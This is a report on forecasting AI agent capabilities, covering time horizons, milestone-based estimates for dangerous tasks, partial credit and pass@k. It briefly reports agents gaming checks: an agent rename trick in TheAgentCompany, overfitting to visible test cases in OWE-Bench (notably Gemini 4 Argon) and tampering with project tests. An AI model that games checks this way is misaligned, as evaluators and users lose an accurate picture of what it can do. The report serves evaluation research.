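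On METR's original set of tasks, the double successes suggested a rising hazard for all five of the most capable models. On the enlarged set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When only tasks that people had been timed completing were included, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour, which can't be tested with METR's data. The hazard would also appear to rise if long tasks were harder for agents per minute of human time. So nobody has yet shown that an agent's chance of failing per minute falls or rises as a run goes on.

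The evidence is clearer on how much tasks of similar length differ in difficulty. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 passed about a third of these tasks on all six runs and failed about a third on all six. If it had a 50% chance of success on each run of each task, all six runs would have the same result on only 3% of the tasks.

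A predicted success rate of 11% on eight-hour tasks may mean that the agent can already do one such task in nine almost every time and the rest almost never. In that case, the average rises smoothly as more tasks become reliable successes, even though each task goes from failure to success abruptly. Someone worried about one particular task can use the horizon to predict roughly how many tasks will make this change in the next year, but not whether that task will be among them.

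### Steps that are unequal or affect each other

The formula p^n also treats all steps as equally hard. Suppose a 50-step task has 49 steps that an agent gets right 99.9% of the time and one that it gets right 10% of the time. The average success rate per step is 98.1%, so the formula gives a 0.981^50, or about 38%, chance of finishing the task. The agent's real chance is just under 10%, because the hard step limits it. Improving on the other 49 steps would hardly help, but success would jump if the agent learned the hard one.

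Success falls more slowly with task length when errors cluster in the same runs than when they are independent. Suppose an agent understands the task in half of its runs and gets each step right 99% of the time, but misreads the instructions in the other half and gets each step right only 91% of the time. Its average reliability on the first step is 95%, and it finishes about 31% of its runs. If errors were independent, it would finish 8%. The agent understood the task in most of the runs that survive the early steps, so the hazard rate appears to fall as the task goes on.

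If an agent can undo a mistake, only the mistakes it fails to repair should count against p, and an evaluator may not be able to tell which those are until much later in the run. METR's researchers read samples of agent runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and noticed that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes, where they had previously repeated actions that didn't work. People may recover better still. Ord points out that humans in METR's data succeeded on about 50% of tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would give them about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. The humans also differed in ability, however, and mixing strong and weak performers flattens a curve in the same way as mixing easy and hard tasks.

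METR suggested in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often have more trouble stringing actions together than performing single ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues built a test that measures only the ability to string actions together. They gave language models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn gives the model a word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model needs no plan, because the turns supply the words in order, and no outside knowledge, because the dictionary is in the prompt.

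All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best of the first group tested, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, lost the correct total within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. That implies an average reliability of at most 95.5% per turn. Larger models stayed correct for many more turns than smaller ones, although their scores on single turns barely differed.

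Sinha and colleagues derive the reason from p^n. A model that completes each step with probability p has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps in a row, which is 34 steps when p is 0.98, 69 at 0.99 and 138 at 0.995. On a test of single steps, accuracy would rise by one percentage point and then by half a point, so progress would seem to slow even though the number of steps roughly doubled each time. Single-step accuracy is a smooth metric, but it gets close to 100% just as success on long tasks begins to climb.

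The models' accuracy per turn also fell as runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the history shown to the model to include a chosen share of wrong answers in the model's own format. With an error-free history, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is a known effect of long prompts. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, showed almost none of this decline. But the more errors the history contained, the worse all these models did on the next turn, and making models larger didn't help. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled record with more errors.

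Self-conditioning does not change the chance of a perfect run in the running-total task, which is what p^n estimates. One error spoils the attempt, so that chance depends only on the model's accuracy when its history is free of errors. Self-conditioning does reduce success on tasks where recovery is possible, because an agent that has made one error becomes more likely to make another. It also lowers the accuracy per turn measured in this experiment, which includes turns after an error, so using that figure as p gives a forecast that is too low.

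The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to complete tasks instead of continuing text, or because the set-up removes their earlier reasoning from the prompt. Deleting the history helped the other models too. Written reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do more than six with 80% accuracy without it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120 with it, Claude Sonnet 4 did 432 and GPT-5 did 2,176.

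The way errors depend on one another can therefore change between generations of models, which affects forecasts. A link function fitted to models that self-condition would have underestimated the success of later models. Sinha and colleagues caution that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, which involves many possible actions and more than one correct plan. However, they also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests.

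### The forecast from March 2025

In March 2025, METR put the best model's time horizon at about one hour and the long-run doubling time at about seven months. Extending that trend by 20 months gives a horizon of 2^(20/7), or about seven hours, in November 2026. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The forecast was too low by a factor of nearly four, and the old trend would not have reached 27 hours until December 2027, 13 months later.

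METR measured the 27 hours on new, harder tasks, so part of the gap could come from the tasks. It couldn't have used the old set, because it considers measurements above 16 hours on that set unreliable. An earlier change of tasks had little effect on comparisons. METR (2026) enlarged the set in January and re-estimated 14 models, and most of the results fell within the old confidence intervals. The November change was bigger. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended. The 27 hours understates progress on the old scale if the new tasks are harder for agents per hour of human time, and overstates it if they are easier.

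The old tasks alone show that the forecast failed, though. The seven-month trend gives three hours for February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released that month. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even its lower end is well above three. The model also solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once.

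A faster trend was already visible in August 2025. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Extending the 135-day rate from GPT-5 to November 2026 gives about 25 hours, very close to METR's figure, while the 210-day rate gives about 11 hours. A forecaster with the right measure and the right data could therefore still have been off by more than a factor of two, depending on how many years of the trend seemed relevant. The evidence for the faster rate was also thin at the time. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier models spent 2025 in the one-to-four-hour range, where METR's original set had only 14 tasks.

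In January 2026, when the leading model's horizon was about five hours, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. By early March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra considered this much too low and guessed over 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is far closer to the January forecast than to the March guess. But both forecasts were about tasks like those in the old set, which can't measure a horizon of 100 hours, so there is no fair way to score them now.

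METR's trend is more trustworthy than its individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would change the trend itself. According to METR's January note, most of the longer tasks have estimated rather than measured human times, and a consistent error in those estimates could distort the measured speed-up in progress in 2025.

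A doubling also doesn't represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) let the data determine how difficulty for AI relates to human time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025. Doubling then got faster, although someone who knew about the easy stretch in March 2025 would have had reason to expect it to slow down.

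### Horizons outside software

METR's tasks are self-contained software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a program can usually mark. The horizon can be very different on other work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. It also cites an OpenAI test of paid freelance programming jobs, where a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. Price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, and METR has no explanation for the result.

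In November 2026 METR added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to mark, and the staff found none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures for agents' performance on the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam derived the longer horizons from models' scores on a different index, so some of the gap may come from that conversion. Even a much smaller gap would matter to a forecaster, since a factor of 33 is a year and a half of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

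## Do partial credit and subtask scores predict full success?

A time horizon summarises an agent's results over many tasks, so it can't show how close the agent is to completing one particular task. Evaluators can measure this by dividing the task into parts and scoring the agent on each. Multiplying the success rates on the parts gives an estimate of full success even when full successes are too rare to observe, but the estimate tends to be too low because agents find routes that the evaluators didn't plan for. Evaluators can also average the parts into a partial-credit score, which ranks models roughly correctly, but an agent with a high average may still almost never finish the task.

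### The milestone method

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini models on dangerous tasks where complete successes are rare, such as spreading to new computers without help. Their milestone method, which Højmark and colleagues later examined, divides a task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order. The evaluators put the agent in the state it would be in after reaching one milestone, for instance by supplying a human-written solution to everything before that point. They then record how often it reaches the next milestone. The estimated chance of end-to-end success is the product of these rates:

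P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of reaching the second milestone after reaching the first. The formula is like p^n, but with p measured separately for each stage.

Suppose a task has four milestones, the last of which is completing it, and the agent has a 10% chance of reaching each one from the point before. It completes the task once in 10,000 attempts on average, so an evaluator who ran the whole task 400 times would have a 96% chance of seeing only failures. If the evaluator instead started 100 runs from the point before each milestone, about ten of each 100 would succeed, and multiplying the four success rates would usually give an estimate within a factor of two of the true rate. Højmark and colleagues proved that, if the agent can only complete the task by passing through every milestone, an estimate from n runs per milestone is never noisier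 than one from n full runs.

If the agent always fails at some milestone, the product of the milestone success rates is zero, but a few runs are too little evidence for that estimate. Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian calculation instead. They assumed beforehand that every possible success rate at a milestone was equally likely, and reported an upper bound that the true chance of success had a 2.5% probability of exceeding. On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. The reported bound was below one in 2,700, according to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026).

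The same calculation applied to 40 failures at the complete task would only put an upper bound of about one in 12 on the success rate. The milestone-based bound is tighter because it assumes that the agent has to pass all four milestones in order.

The bound also covers only a single attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts the same record of failures could cover if the total risk must stay below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record covers up to 185 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps the progress it has made, the record covers ten. The second case applies to an intruder who keeps control of one machine while trying to reach the next. Both figures assume that the agent will never do better in real use than it did from the evaluators' prepared starting points, an assumption the test can't confirm.

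### Measuring an expert's help in bits

For milestones that an agent can't complete, Phuong and colleagues used a method called expert best-of-N. At each step the model generates N possible actions, and the evaluators rank them by the probability the model assigned to each. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first action that looks likely to make progress. Picking the i-th action counts as log2(i(i+1)) bits of help, which is 1 bit for the first action, about 2.6 for the second and about 3.6 for the third.

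Each bit halves the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone. Choosing option i therefore multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i+1)), which is 1/2 for the first option, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. If the expert picks the first option twice and then the third, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or 1/48. The fractions for an endless list of options add up to 1, so they can serve as a probability distribution over the expert's choices.

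However, the estimate halves even when the expert accepts the model's most likely action. The 50-step agent with a per-step reliability of 0.99 completes its task 61% of the time, but this method would estimate its chance of success at no more than one in a quadrillion. The error is largest for long chains of easy steps.

Højmark and colleagues show that no link function can correct this. Each trivial step added to the end of an easy task, such as printing "hello world", adds at least one bit but hardly changes the agent's chance of success. With enough of these steps, the easy task has the same bit count as a hard one, so any link function must predict the same success rate for both. A sound correction would use the ratio of the action's probability without the expert to its probability when the expert chooses. This ratio is close to 1 on a step where almost any action works, but the method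 never uses a factor above 1/2.

### A test on ten tasks

To check both methods, Højmark and colleagues needed tasks that agents complete often enough for the true success rate to be measurable. They chose ten, which they say came mainly from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The agents used a terminal, ran Python code and solved logic and maths problems, and each stage depended on the one before. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o for six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo for four.

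They ran each task 100 times from start to finish. For the milestone method, they made 100 runs per milestone, starting each from a randomly chosen successful run of the previous milestone. For expert best-of-N, they averaged up to three runs per task, with 16 options at every step. They graded the full runs both strictly, requiring a correct submission at every milestone in order, and by outcome, based only on the final answer.

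| Task (milestones) | Milestone estimate (upper bound) | True rate, strict grading | True rate, outcome grading | Expert best-of-N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent script (2) | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Debugging (2) | 36% (45%) | 30% | 40% | 5% |
| Marathon pace (2) | 18% (23%) | 20% | 25% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence (3) | 67% (75%) | 72% | 76% | 14% |
| Secret Santa (3) | 32% (40%) | 38% | 48% | 2% |
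| Scavenger hunt (5) | 39% (48%) | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Food sales (2) | 77% (84%) | 73% | 95% | 6% |
| Fibonacci square (3) | 25% (33%) | 27% | 29% | 2% |
| Freon volume (2) | 56% (65%) | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling (8) | 95% (97%) | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

Under strict grading, the milestone method was well calibrated: the true rate fell outside its 97.5% interval on only one task. Under outcome grading, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the estimate was too low every time. The misses on marathon pace and the Collatz sequence are small enough to be noise in the 100 full runs, but those on the scavenger hunt and freon volume are much too large to be noise.

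Expert best-of-N underestimated success on all ten tasks, and its estimates had little correlation with the true rates. The repeated doubling task shows why. The agent submits 1 and keeps doubling it, and it succeeds 96% of the time, but eight first-choice picks already lower the estimate to (1/2)^8, or 0.4%.

The milestone estimates were too low because the method counts only one route to the answer. In the scavenger hunt, 79 runs ended with the right answer, but only 46 of them had submitted the right value at every stage. The other 33 skipped a milestone, did things in another order or failed to submit an intermediate result. These tasks were deliberately sequential, which favoured the milestone method. Højmark and colleagues expect larger errors on realistic work such as debugging a big codebase, where someone can sensibly fix the bugs in many orders.

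The method was designed for tasks where success is rare, but the size of its errors on such tasks remains uncertain. Only the agent-script task had a true success rate below 20%. The estimate for that task was 30 times too low under outcome grading, but this comparison rests on three successful runs.

The milestone method can also overestimate the chance of full success, because an agent that starts from a tidy human-written solution may do better than one that continues from its own messy work. Its estimate therefore isn't a dependable lower bound either, although the test suggests that routes missed by the milestones are usually the bigger problem.

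Underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it. An evaluator who treats a small product of subtask success rates as proof of safety also has to show that no unplanned route is easier, which gets harder as agents become more inventive. A rise in the product from one in 10,000 to one in 100 over two model generations is stronger evidence of danger than a small product is of safety, because an overlooked route could only make the agent more capable than it looks.

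Højmark and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from the study of rare events that don't need a prescribed route. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes one of these, adaptive multilevel splitting. The researcher starts many random trials, scores them, replaces the low scorers with altered copies of the rest, then repeats this with a higher threshold. The product of the surviving fractions estimates the chance of reaching the final threshold. Any route counts as long as the score rises along it. The paper's version alters the copies by following the score's gradient, which evaluators usually can't calculate for an agent that works through outside tools. They would also need a score that rises steadily on the way to success, and for agents the obvious candidate is partial credit.

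### A high average and a weak last step

Suppose an agent has to complete ten steps in order. It gets each of the first nine right 99% of the time and the last one right 1% of the time. On average it completes 8.6 of the ten steps, but it finishes the task in only 0.9% of attempts. If developers raise its reliability on the last step to 90%, the average rises only to 9.4 steps, but the success rate rises to 82%.

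The formula p^n forecasts far too high a success rate, as it did for the 50-step task with one hard step. Applied to an average of 8.6 steps, it predicts success in 75% of attempts. When the last step improves, the forecast rises only to 89%, so a forecaster would see modest progress and miss the agent's change from almost useless to mostly reliable.

A failed attempt can earn up to 90% of the marks on a task with ten equal parts. An average score of 86% is therefore compatible with any success rate from zero to 86%. The average guarantees some complete successes only when it is above 90%, and an average of 95% guarantees that at least half of the attempts succeed.

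Separate scores for each step would show where the agent fails. Starting the agent at step ten would also cut the work per run to about a tenth, but the agent would still succeed only 1% of the time, barely more often than on the whole task. Subtask scores give early warning when the difficulty is spread over several stages, as in the four-milestone example. When one step causes nearly all the failures, the evaluator needs a graded measure of progress on that step.

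In *AgentBoard*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 19 language models in nine environments and measured a "progress rate", which for most tasks is the highest share of subgoals the agent had met at any point. On database questions, the 34-billion-parameter version of Meta's CodeLlama had a progress rate of 60% and a success rate of 13%. The 13-billion version made less progress, 53%, but succeeded on 25%. The larger model often failed at the last step, which was to produce the "finish" action that ends the task. That fault looks easy to fix, and if so, the larger model was closer to success than its success rate suggested. A forecaster couldn't have known from the progress rate alone whether the remaining problem was this easy or very hard.

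An agent may also be able to do every part of a task but rarely do them all in the same run. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks in two simulated banks, with eight attempts per task. In one task, the agent must settle the sale of a truck, pay off a loan, divide up the remaining money and report accurately on the release of the title. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reported accurately on the title in all eight attempts and divided the money correctly in two of them. In both of those, its loan payment differed from the approved amount by $20.47, so it never completed the task.

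*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, finds that agents frequently fail a task as a whole even when they make most tool calls correctly or satisfy most of the constraints on a plan. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, agents passed between 52% and 66% of the test cases on average even in failed runs.

### Partial and full scores side by side

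These cases show that partial credit can mislead about a particular agent or task. Recent benchmarks that report both partial credit and full success offer some evidence about whether one predicts the other across a large set of tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models on 100 programming tasks, with about 500 runs per model. Each task has a list of weighted criteria, typically about ten.

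| Model | Average partial score | Runs with full marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% |

The models fall in almost the same order in both columns. The exception is DeepSeek's model, which got full marks three times as often as Qwen despite a slightly lower partial score. The partial score doubles from the bottom of the table to the top, while the rate of full marks rises more than 20-fold. Partial credit differs widely among models that almost never succeed, which is what a forecaster hopes for in a proxy.

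However, the link function can't be p^n, where n is the number of criteria. If ten criteria were equally hard and independent, an average score of 67.3% would imply full marks in 2% of runs. The actual rate is 13 times higher, probably because errors cluster in the same runs.

Fitting a relationship between partial scores and full marks gives much better predictions. In this table, the rate of full marks is roughly the partial score raised to a power between 3 and 4. Using only the four weakest models' results, the fitted power averages 3.7. Applying that power to Claude Opus 5.5's partial score of 67.3% predicts full marks in 23% of its runs, close to the actual 26.6%.

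This backtest is flattering because its formula was chosen with all seven results in view. It also uses the strongest model's actual partial score, which a real forecaster would have to predict. The four weak models' rates of full marks come from between five and 19 successful runs each. With 20 runs per model instead of 500, Qwen and Grok would probably have had no successes to fit a curve to. Fitting the power to Qwen alone predicts 19% for Claude Opus 5.5, and fitting it to DeepSeek's model predicts 29%.

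*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, gave agents 175 office tasks in a simulated software company and awarded points at checkpoints. An agent's partial score on a task is half the percentage of points it earns, plus 50 percentage points if it completes the whole task. An agent that earns 90% of the points but doesn't finish therefore scores 45%. Because the partial score includes a bonus for full success, it is bound to correlate with full success.

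Subtracting the bonus gives the share of points each model earned on the tasks it failed. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%, so it earned 48% of the points overall and 26% on the tasks it failed. GPT-4o completed 8.6% and earned 18% of the points on its failures. The weakest commercial model completed 1.7% and earned 8%. Progress on failed tasks separated models with low success rates, but it was nearly the same for the top three, at 26% or 27%, while their success rates ranged from 24% to 30%.

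On some tasks, partial credit barely predicts full success. On AgentBoard's simulated shopping site, most models had progress rates around 70%. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model had a progress rate of 72.7% and completed 31.9% of the purchases, while Lemur had a progress rate of 71.8% and completed 11.6%. Nearly every model could easily earn points for finding a roughly suitable product, but the models differed in how often they met all the requirements.

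In Bank-World, some models ranked differently on average reward than on full completion. On tasks without further instructions from a user, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a higher average reward than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.51 against 0.44) but completed fewer attempts (38.5% against 42%). Gemini's average was higher because 28 of its 200 attempts earned partial credit, compared with four of Claude's. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the reversal may be due to chance.

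Partial marks were rare in Bank-World because Rupawalla gave zero to any attempt that failed a mandatory requirement. Of the 1,600 attempts, 812 scored zero, 658 earned full marks and 130 fell in between. This is a sensible way to grade banking, since a payment made without approval shouldn't earn credit for correct calculations. But it makes the score nearly as abrupt as pass or fail, so a forecaster loses most of the information about near misses. That information is still in the separate verdicts on each criterion. For example, among attempts on those single-instruction tasks that got the main decision right, 30% left required actions undone.

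The benchmark by Vrdoljak and colleagues gives partial credit but penalises work that a maintainer would reject. Failing an essential criterion usually caps the score, for example at 60%, and only a few violations, such as tampering with the project's own tests, reduce it to zero. About one run in ten lost marks this way.

### Arbitrary weights

The evaluator decides how many points each part of a task is worth, and that choice affects whether the score rises smoothly. In the ten-step example, fixing the agent's last step raises its average score from 86% to 94% if all steps have equal weight, but from 48% to 89% if the last step is worth half of the points. An evaluator can therefore make the same runs show a gradual rise or a sudden jump by changing the weights, as Schaeffer and colleagues did by moving a cutoff.

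The pass mark can be equally arbitrary. *AgencyBench* (2026) counts a task as passed when the agent reaches 60% of the available score, so its pass rate would include many attempts that would fail on other benchmarks. If two benchmarks had the same tasks but different pass marks, an ability could appear a model generation earlier on the one with the lower mark.

Some checkpoints also reward an agent for doing nothing. *MacAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on Apple desktop software, gives points for leaving existing files undamaged, so agents that never complete a task still get a small score. Two models that both succeed 1.4% of the time get partial-credit scores of 12.9% and 8.9%. Partial credit does distinguish them, but a forecaster should first subtract what an idle agent would score. Vrdoljak and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring every grader to give an untouched codebase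 zero.

Ma and colleagues rewrote the subgoals for a set of science tasks because the originals were sparse and unevenly weighted. Their progress rates correlated above 0.95 with ratings by four of the paper's authors on every task they checked. This shows that the metric matches people's sense of how far an agent got. Forecasters need to know whether agents that get further will soon finish, and these correlations aren't evidence of that.

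### When agents or developers aim at the partial score

Partial scores are also useful for training, because an agent that always fails gets no feedback from a pass-or-fail reward. *OS-Themis* (2026), for example, identifies about seven milestones per task in the runs of agents that operate graphical interfaces, and builds a reward signal from them. This training may well make agents better at whole tasks, but it can also teach them to satisfy the checks without completing the task.

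Agents sometimes take such shortcuts already. In TheAgentCompany, an agent couldn't find the right colleague on the chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name. A checkpoint based only on the recipient's name would have counted a message to this user as progress.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft. To measure how far a visible score can differ from the real one, evaluators scored each agent's final work on both the example cases it had been given and a hidden set. On the 21 tasks where the researchers could apply the same scoring formula to both sets, the 14 models scored an average of 18 points higher on the cases they had been given.

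The gap varies between models, so a forecaster can't simply subtract it. It was between 10 and 22 points for 13 of the 14 models, but 35 points for Gemini 4 Argon. The two scores still ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96, though Gemini 4 Argon would have ranked fifth overall instead of eighth on the visible cases alone. On one task, where agents write a program that rebuilds three-dimensional parts from drawings, its best attempt reproduced two example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 and 0.00 on two similar hidden parts.

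The visible score was least reliable for software, where one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases. Agents underestimated the gap between visible and hidden scores, expecting it to be about five points. On two tasks, Cole and colleagues gave finished runs another hour with instructions to validate every change against the example cases. This didn't improve the hidden scores, probably because more checks on the same examples reveal little about other cases.

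They don't know why Gemini 4 Argon fitted its examples so closely. They suggest that its training may have rewarded passing visible tests, but they haven't tested this explanation for any model. If it is right, a change in one developer's training could raise a partial score by more than a typical model generation does, without bringing the agent closer to finishing real work. Hidden test cases guard against this only while they stay out of training, so a forecaster who relies on partial credit needs new ones for each new model.

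## Can many attempts reveal success before it shows in one?

Partial credit depends on weights that the evaluator chooses and on checks that an agent may learn to satisfy. An alternative is to keep the pass-or-fail score and run the agent many more times. An agent that completes a task once in 1,000 runs will probably fail every time in 20 runs, but will almost certainly succeed at least once in 5,000. Researchers have measured success rates of around one in 100,000 in small language models this way, and have used them to forecast the scores of larger models. For agents the method is expensive, and it gives no warning about tasks that the agent can't yet do at all. The little evidence available suggests that one generation's occasional successes often become routine for the next, but it is much less informative about when this will happen.

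### How many runs it takes to see a rare success

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in k runs, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A success rate of 0.1% gives a pass@1000 of about 63%, so 1,000 runs would still produce no successes more than a third of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success requires about 3,000 runs. Zero successes in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, because an agent with that rate still fails ten times in a row 5% of the time.

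Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from n runs of which c succeeded. The usual estimator, from a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues, is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose that three runs out of ten succeed. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 21 of these contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Putting the observed 30% into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives only 83%, and this shortcut is too low on average. The estimator is unbiased, but as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out, it needs at least k runs of each task.

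It also can't find successes that the runs didn't contain. If c is zero, the estimate is zero for every k. The early warning comes from making more runs, and the 50-step task from the start of this report shows how much warning there could be. As before, the per-step failure rate halves with each generation:

| Generation | Per-step reliability | One run succeeds | At least one of 100 succeeds | All of eight succeed |
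| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.001% | 0.1% | about 0% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.5% | 40% | about 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 8% | over 99.9% | about 0% |
| 4 | 0.975 | 28% | about 100% | 0.004% |
| 5 | 0.988 | 53% | about 100% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 0.994 | 73% | about 100% | 8% |
| 7 | 0.997 | 86% | about 100% | 29% |
| 8 | 0.998 | 92% | about 100% | 53% |

Pass@100 exceeds 50% at least two generations before pass@1, and pass^8 does so three generations after pass@1. All three columns reflect the same steady improvement. But pass@100 gives no such lead if the agent lacks a skill needed for one of the steps.

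### Forecasting from smaller models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early forecast based on pass rates. The test was HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. OpenAI fitted a power law to models trained with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

−E[log(pass rate)] = α × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, α and b are positive constants, and E is an average over problems. OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished, using only information available before training began, so the forecast is much better evidence than a backtest.

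The prediction was accurate, but it covered only problems on which success was already visible. OpenAI wrote that very low pass rates are "difficult or impossible to estimate", and restricted the formula to problems that every model had solved at least once when given many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart shows the third-easiest group. OpenAI reported that predictions for the other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

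The formula also predicts an average of logarithms, not the average pass rate that people usually quote. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45%, but averaging the logarithms corresponds to a rate of 3%. To recover the average pass rate, a forecaster also needs to know how success rates vary between problems.

Hu and colleagues tried to measure the low pass rates that OpenAI had left out. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a problem until r of them pass, then divides r by the number of attempts, K. Easy problems therefore need few attempts and hard ones need many. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts. Such a small r makes the estimates rough, because an early lucky pass has a large effect. If the true success rate is 0.1%, the estimate averages about 0.7% with r = 1 and about 0.2% with r = 2.

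They trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. If the loss on each token of the answer follows a power law in the number of parameters, N, the success rate should be exp(−cN^(−α)), where c and α are constants. Plotting log(−log(success rate)) against log N then gives a straight line. The smaller models had success rates of around one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would have scored as zero, and on three tasks their results did lie close to a line. Hu and colleagues extended the lines from the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the largest. They made one set of predictions from average success rates and another from a separate curve for each problem:

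| Task (model series) | Actual success rate | Predicted from averages | Predicted problem by problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval (1) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval (2) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding (2) | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie (2) | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's headline result is its first problem-by-problem forecast, which missed the true value by only 0.05%. The other three missed by 1.7%, 3% and 19%, and the rougher method missed by between 9% and 21%. For problems with too few successes to fit a curve, Hu and colleagues also used the model's loss on a known correct answer. The extrapolation was also short. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next one and about 2.6 times the training compute, whereas OpenAI had extrapolated by a factor of 1,000. Still, an error of even 20% is impressive for a success rate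 of 0.26%, since 100 ordinary attempts would usually have produced no successes.

Other tasks did not follow the line. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that ask a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, such as dates in an odd format. On five, success increasingly outpaced the law's prediction, a pattern they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so there were too few data points to judge.

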